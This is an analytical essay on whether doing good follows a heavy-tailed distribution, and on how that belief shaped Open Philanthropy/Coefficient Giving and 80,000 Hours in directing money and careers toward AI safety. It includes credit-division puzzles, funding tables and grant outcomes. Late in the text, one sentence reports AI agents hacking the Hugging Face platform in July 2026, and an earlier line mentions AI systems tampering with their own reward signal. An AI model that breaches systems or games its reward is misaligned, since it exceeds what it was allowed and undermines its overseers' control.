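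These results suggest that some popular career advice is optimistic. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* suggests that in fields like research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times. In the physics data, a scientist at the 90th percentile has about 1.5 times as many citations as one at the 80th, and a scientist at the 95th has about twice as many as one at the 80th. For Q alone, the 90th percentile is only 1.2 times the 80th.

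### Output is not impact

Even a perfect forecast of citations or company value would not be a forecast of good done. 80,000 Hours points out that citations can be heavy-tailed when scientific ability is not, because researchers tend to cite papers that are already well known. Similarly, a slight difference in a book's quality or timing can lead to a huge difference in sales, because a publisher can sell any number of copies without further work from the author, and existing fans help the next book succeed. A start-up's value depends partly on its market, its investors and the rest of its team, and it measures what owners can earn rather than what everyone else gains.

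A worker's impact also depends on who would otherwise have done the job. Suppose the best applicant would do 10 units of good a year, the runner-up 9 and a typical person in the field 1. Hiring the best applicant instead of the runner-up adds only 1 unit a year to that organisation's work, even though the best applicant does 9 more than a typical person. A full calculation would also subtract the good the successful applicant would have done elsewhere and include the effects of the runner-up taking another job, possibly displacing somebody there.

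The shape of the tail affects how replaceable the best person is. If output follows a power law with an alpha of 1.2, the best performer typically produces about 1.8 times as much as the runner-up. If output varies only as much as Q does among physicists, the best of 1,000 people typically produces about 10 percent more than the runner-up.

### Joint causes and individual credit

A more basic objection is that nobody can divide the good that many people do together into individual amounts. Sarah Weiler made this argument in *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* (2024), on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. She accepted that it is very important to tell helpful actions from useless or harmful ones, but denied that clearly helpful actions differ vastly in value, or that some individuals matter orders of magnitude more than everyone else.

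Weiler argued that every outcome has many causes. The inventors of the polio vaccine would have achieved little without the people who distributed it and the public's willingness to take it. A president can pass good policies only with the help of many others and within limits set by public opinion. Parents, teachers and friends also shape a person's decision to act. If all these people share the credit, she concluded, no individual's share is likely to be enormous.

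She also worries that belief in huge differences encourages arrogance among people who think they are exceptional and leads people to undervalue teachers, nurses and ordinary civic work. These are reasons to be careful about promoting the idea, but not evidence that it is false.

Jeff Kaufman replied with an example in which two people have jobs that do neither good nor harm, but one gives $100,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities and the other gives $1,000. He asked whether the first donor's expected impact is 100 times the second's. Weiler agreed that it is, other things being equal. Within two weeks of publishing the essay, she added an appendix tentatively accepting that for some decisions, the difference people's actions make follows a power law. She still thinks that counting supporting work narrows the spread considerably, and that uncertainty narrows it further when people compare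 options in advance. Kaufman's example is narrower than the usual claim because his donors differ in how much they give, not in how much good each dollar does.

Another commenter on Weiler's essay considered a project that other people have nearly finished, where one person's action determines whether it succeeds. The commenter argued that this person does not deserve all the credit, but should count the whole difference between success and failure when deciding whether to act. If someone else would step in, the person should count only the difference between what they would achieve and what the replacement would.

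This reply works for one person whose colleagues' plans are fixed, but it can fail for a group whose contributions depend on one another. Suppose a project produces 90 units of good with three people and nothing if anyone leaves, while each person could produce 40 units working alone. If two are certain to stay, the third should stay as well, because leaving would lose 90 units and gain 40. If all three reason this way, they produce 90 units together instead of the 120 they could have produced separately. A participant in the same discussion raised this problem and warned that people rarely know what others would otherwise do, so they may crowd onto one project.

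Some commenters suggested using Shapley values, which credit each person with the average difference they make across every order in which the group could have formed. Here only the last person to join makes a difference, so each is credited with a third of the 90 units, or 30. Since that is less than the 40 units each could produce elsewhere, all three would leave, and the total would rise to 120. But if two of them were going to stay regardless, the same rule would still tell the third to leave, which would gain 40 units and lose 90. Neither rule is reliable unless the three can coordinate.

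Uncertainty about what other people will do also reduces the good a person can expect to do. If each of the other two has an independent 50 percent chance of staying, the third can expect a quarter of 90 units, or 22.5, from joining, and so should work elsewhere. Weiler adds that some valuable results, such as a healthy democracy, require many people to take actions that each make almost no difference. In principle, a small chance of changing the outcome can still justify such an action, but she doubts that people can usually estimate that chance.

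Joint causation also creates a problem for the claim that a few people do most of the good. In the example, each person makes a difference of 90 units when the others stay, and these differences add up to 270, three times what the project produces. The differences can therefore help one person compare options but cannot be treated as shares of a total. Calculating the share of the world's good done by the top 1 percent of people requires a rule for dividing credit, and different rules can give different answers.

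## How the claim guided money and careers toward AI safety

Neither the health data nor the studies of performance covered work on AI safety. When Open Philanthropy made that work a priority in 2016, it relied on historical examples, an analogy with investing and its staff's own judgement. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who led Open Philanthropy at the time, had described the general approach that April, calling it "hits-based giving". A hits-based funder backs many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few enormous successes to justify the total spending.

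The approach compares grants by expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A grant certain to prevent 500 early deaths is worth the same as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky thought the risky grant would often be better. Some of philanthropy's greatest successes looked unpromising at first. The Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick paid for early research on the contraceptive pill. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, an updated version of the argument, adds the polio vaccine. Foundations can wait decades for results because they don't answer to voters or shareholders. Venture capitalists already make most of their money from a few investments.

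Karnofsky concluded that a hits-based funder should not insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, and should expect its best grants to look speculative to outsiders. But bad grants look speculative too, so a funder who follows this advice loses a useful warning sign. A heavy tail is a reason to tolerate failure, but it doesn't show that a particular risky grant is worth making. A 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is as good, on average, as a safe grant that prevents 500. If the chance is actually 5 percent, the risky grant is half as good as the safe one, and a funder can rarely tell those two probabilities apart.

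### The 2016 decision on AI

Karnofsky (2016) applied this philosophy to AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He asked whether each cause's most extreme outcome could compare with the most significant developments in history. He thought most could not, but that AI might bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He called such AI "transformative" and put the chance of its arriving within 20 years at 10 percent or more, though he was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1 percent.

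Karnofsky gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers, who seemed to be answering without much thought. He relied more on detailed discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were also his close friends. At the end of 2026, his forecast looks cautious. Many experts now think transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

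Karnofsky announced the decision in a second post that month, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He judged the cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra work could bring), and called AI "something of an outlier" in importance. A 10 percent chance that the work will matter reduces its expected value tenfold, but he thought the stakes more than made up for this because they were so much higher than those of any American policy issue Open Philanthropy had considered. He also found few other large funders.

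He had mainly doubted that the problem was tractable, because research done too early might not apply to the AI that people eventually built. The 20-year forecast weakened this objection, as did a list of technical problems that researchers could already study, such as how to stop an AI system from tampering with its own reward signal.

At first, Open Philanthropy committed mostly senior staff time because few grants were ready to make. Karnofsky worried that his advisers and the effective altruism community formed an echo chamber, so his team asked 35 AI researchers outside its circle for their views and spoke with 25. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk.

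The decision depended at least as much on Karnofsky's forecast about transformative AI as on hits-based giving. Someone who accepted hits-based giving but put the chance of transformative AI at 0.1 percent would value the work a hundredth as highly as he did. Karnofsky wrote that without his forecast, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

### Choosing the problem first

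80,000 Hours compared cause areas and concluded that people should choose a problem before they choose a solution. After correcting for error, it guessed that the best measurable programmes within an area are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, but it thinks the areas themselves often differ a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* sets out the argument. Some problems seem more than 100 times as important as others, and some seem more than 100 times as neglected. Neglect matters because extra work brings diminishing returns. If the returns are logarithmic, then:

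total benefit = constant × log(resources)

value of the next dollar = constant ÷ resources

On this formula, the next dollar does 100 times as much good for a problem with a hundredth of the money, all else being equal. Multiplying the two differences gives a factor of 10,000. 80,000 Hours sees strong arguments against acting on such a large figure and suggests about 1,000. It guesses that moving from a typical social issue in a rich country to global poverty multiplies a person's impact by 10 to 100, and that moving from poverty to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) multiplies it by 10 to 100 again. According to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the charity's 2016 scores already made AI risk over a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries.

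Some data support the first of these steps. The average programme in DCP2 gains 23 healthy years per $1,000, while even the top 2.5 percent of British public health measures gain 15 per £1,000. But differences between areas can be modest. Among Washington State's beneficial policies, school programmes have an average benefit-cost ratio about four times that of criminal justice programmes.

The case for moving from poverty to existential risk has no comparable data behind it. It depends on estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, how far extra work reduces that likelihood, and how much future generations count. These estimates are probably less reliable than DCP2's, so regression to the mean should reduce them more. Even if error makes up only half the variance, a cause that appears 1,000 times as good as the typical one is more likely to be about 32 times as good.

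AI safety has also become less neglected. When 80,000 Hours wrote its argument, research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human values, received under $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to a somewhat broader set of AI safety work. By the logarithmic formula, a tenfold rise in funding makes the next dollar a tenth as valuable, unless the work has become more important or more tractable. Coefficient Giving believes it has become both. It thinks transformative AI is closer, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) adds that more capable AI systems have made safety experiments easier.

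Large differences between causes do not mean that everyone should work on the top one. 80,000 Hours once advised someone to take a senior post in international development policy instead of a junior one in emerging technology, because the person could contribute about 100 times as much in the senior post.

### The turn toward advanced AI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three main reasons: AGI by 2030 is plausible, people can still influence it before laws and norms are settled, and the charity is well placed to help them do so. The charity acknowledged that it was "taking a bet". It kept its older material online but largely stopped researching careers in other areas.

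None of these reasons is about heavy tails. The belief that causes differ enormously had helped put AI at the top of the charity's list in 2016, but the new urgency came from AI progress. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* likewise argues from the speed of that progress, the severity of the risks and its estimate that only a few thousand people are working on them.

Concern for future generations is a separate premise, and it makes preventing extinction far more important. But a person who cares only about people alive today could still give AI safety top priority. If the work eliminated a 1 percent chance that AI would kill all 8 billion of them, it would save 80 million lives in expectation. The case for AI safety then depends far more on the size of that probability, and on how much the work can reduce it, than on the moral premise.

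AI safety's share of Coefficient Giving's grants has risen quickly.

| Year | AI safety | All causes | AI safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | roughly $650 million | about a quarter |
| 2025 | $351 million | over $1 billion | about a third |
| 2026 (expected) | over $1 billion | $2 billion | about half |

The AI figures come from Coefficient Giving and cover technical safety, security and building up the field. The 2024 total is an estimate based on Coefficient Giving's statement that its giving grew by more than 50 percent in 2025. The expected total for 2026 comes from *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

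In that interview, Alexander Berger, the chief executive, described the original bet as hits-based, with a low probability of a very big outcome. He came from the global health side and at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. AI progress did more than the hits-based argument to change his mind. In his annual letter, he wrote that people who expected AGI soon had predicted events much more accurately than he had. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be ready to spend them.

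Much of the field's money therefore depends on one organisation's reasoning. Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 percent of what the main funders gave in 2025, based on estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin*. 80,000 Hours does not provide a fully independent second opinion, because Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was its largest funder.

### Have the bets paid off?

The historical cases show that a risky grant can succeed on a vast scale, but not how often this happens, because researchers chose the cases because they succeeded. The benefits of the Green Revolution would outweigh the cost of many failed grants, but nobody can judge the strategy of making risky grants without knowing how many equally bold projects achieved nothing. Each success also had many causes besides the grant.

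Coefficient Giving admits failures. Its work on gene drives, a genetic technology for controlling malaria, has not yet saved lives, and most of the pandemic funding its grantees lobbied for never came through. But it gives no overall success rate. The three hits it cites are in protein design, housing reform and farm animal welfare, not AI safety.

Its annual letter does include AI safety among its biggest wins. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 each. It reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Another grantee, Redwood Research, was one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate after AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. These results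 suggest that early grants built a field whose skills people now need. They don't show how much the field has reduced the risk of catastrophe, or how many of the alumni would have entered it anyway.

AI safety has no catalogue of results comparable to DCP2. The researcher Nuño Sempere instead asked other researchers to estimate the relative value of Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants. Such estimates can expose disagreements, but they are opinions about the grants rather than measurements of their effects. A wide spread in the estimates could mean that the grants differ greatly in value, or that the researchers hold different beliefs about AI.

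Coefficient Giving's staff may know more than they can publish. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* mentions more than a decade of learning from what past grants achieved and from private information about grantees. Outsiders cannot check this knowledge, and even insiders learn slowly when successes are rare. If each grant has a one in a hundred chance of success, a funder has a 37 percent chance of seeing no successes in its first hundred grants.

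Smaller funders make the same assumption. EA Funds, which pools donations, opened a Transformative AI Fund in 2026 and asked donors to accept "power-law payoffs", in which most grants return little or nothing. The fund it replaced had made over 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $42,000. EA Funds reports that many organisations got their first money from these grants, but it doesn't report how the benefits were distributed among them.

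### The negative tail

The philosophers Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea argue that the usual reasons for expecting a heavy positive tail also support a heavy negative one. If a project's impact is the product of several factors, including its effect on each person, a harmful project with wide reach does enormous harm. History includes disasters as well as successes, and a charity market that fails to reward the best projects may also fail to stop the worst. An ambitious project can also crowd out a more competent team that would have succeeded, and the harm may then be as large as the hoped-for benefit.

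A few disasters can outweigh many successes, and a funder who looks only at the best examples would miss this. If 99 projects each do 1 unit of good and the hundredth does 200 units of harm, the group does 101 units of net harm.

Washington State's data give this argument some support. Roughly 70 policies, 19 percent of the total, were harmful. Their median benefit-cost ratio was -0.8, but the worst 2.5 percent of them, only about two policies, averaged -140. Measurement error can also make a useless policy look harmful. The harm was smaller than the good, since including the harmful policies lowers the average ratio from 22 to about 16. The health datasets contain few harmful programmes, but they mostly cover plausible options.

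Karnofsky warned in 2016 that people trying to do good in AI safety could easily do harm. He thought that publicity about the risks had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage, which could lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. Funding research without leading researchers' support could make people take the field less seriously. People who wanted early regulation would have considered it a benefit, so people can disagree even about whether an effect is good or bad. 80,000 Hours says that people can also do a lot of accidental harm in jobs at AI companies.

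Coefficient Giving now asks its staff to consider the worst plausible outcome of a grant as well as the best, and aims to fund projects whose worst case is acceptable. This guards better against harms that staff foresee than against those they don't, and moving quickly may leave less time to find the latter. In 2016 Karnofsky wanted a good deal of reflection before major grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation.

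Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argues that side effects also narrow the differences in charities' effectiveness. Suppose one charity does 1,000 units of direct good per dollar and another does 1, but both also do 100 units through their wider influence on society. The first is then only about 11 times as good (1,100 ÷ 101), rather than 1,000 times. The argument fails if side effects are small or grow in proportion to direct effects. If side effects can be negative, they may even change which charity does more good.

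### Many recruits or a few exceptional people?

People who agree that AI safety needs more talent can still disagree about whom to recruit. Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and directs newcomers to introductory courses. Berger also calls recruiting and empowering exceptional people the closest thing he knows to "an unalloyed good". Because mentors and money are limited, a training programme has to decide how selective to be.

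The case for selectivity is strongest when a few people will do most of the good and recruiters can identify them. Some of Coefficient Giving's largest bets, such as $160 million for a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, follow this logic. The negative tail is another reason to be selective, since recruiting a careless person may be worse than recruiting no one. But the research on careers found that outstanding performance is hard to predict. When Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard to lead its farm animal work in 2015, it worried publicly that he was too inexperienced. Berger now credits him and his team with improving the lives of billions of animals.

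Recruiters can partly avoid the choice by inviting many people to apply and accepting few. MATS admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants, so a cohort of 100 requires roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applications. This approach works only if the selection process favours the people who will contribute most, and testing that requires comparing the careers of accepted and rejected applicants.

The answer also depends on which people are scarce. Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for a grantmaking job because too few people applied, but a shortage of grantmakers doesn't imply a shortage of junior researchers. EA Funds thinks the field has plenty of ways to train people but too few organisations to employ them. If so, training more researchers may mainly increase competition for the same jobs, unless some of them start organisations. EA Funds believes more people would try to start one if early money were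 easier to get, and that whether a pilot project goes ahead often depends on a first grant of $25,000.
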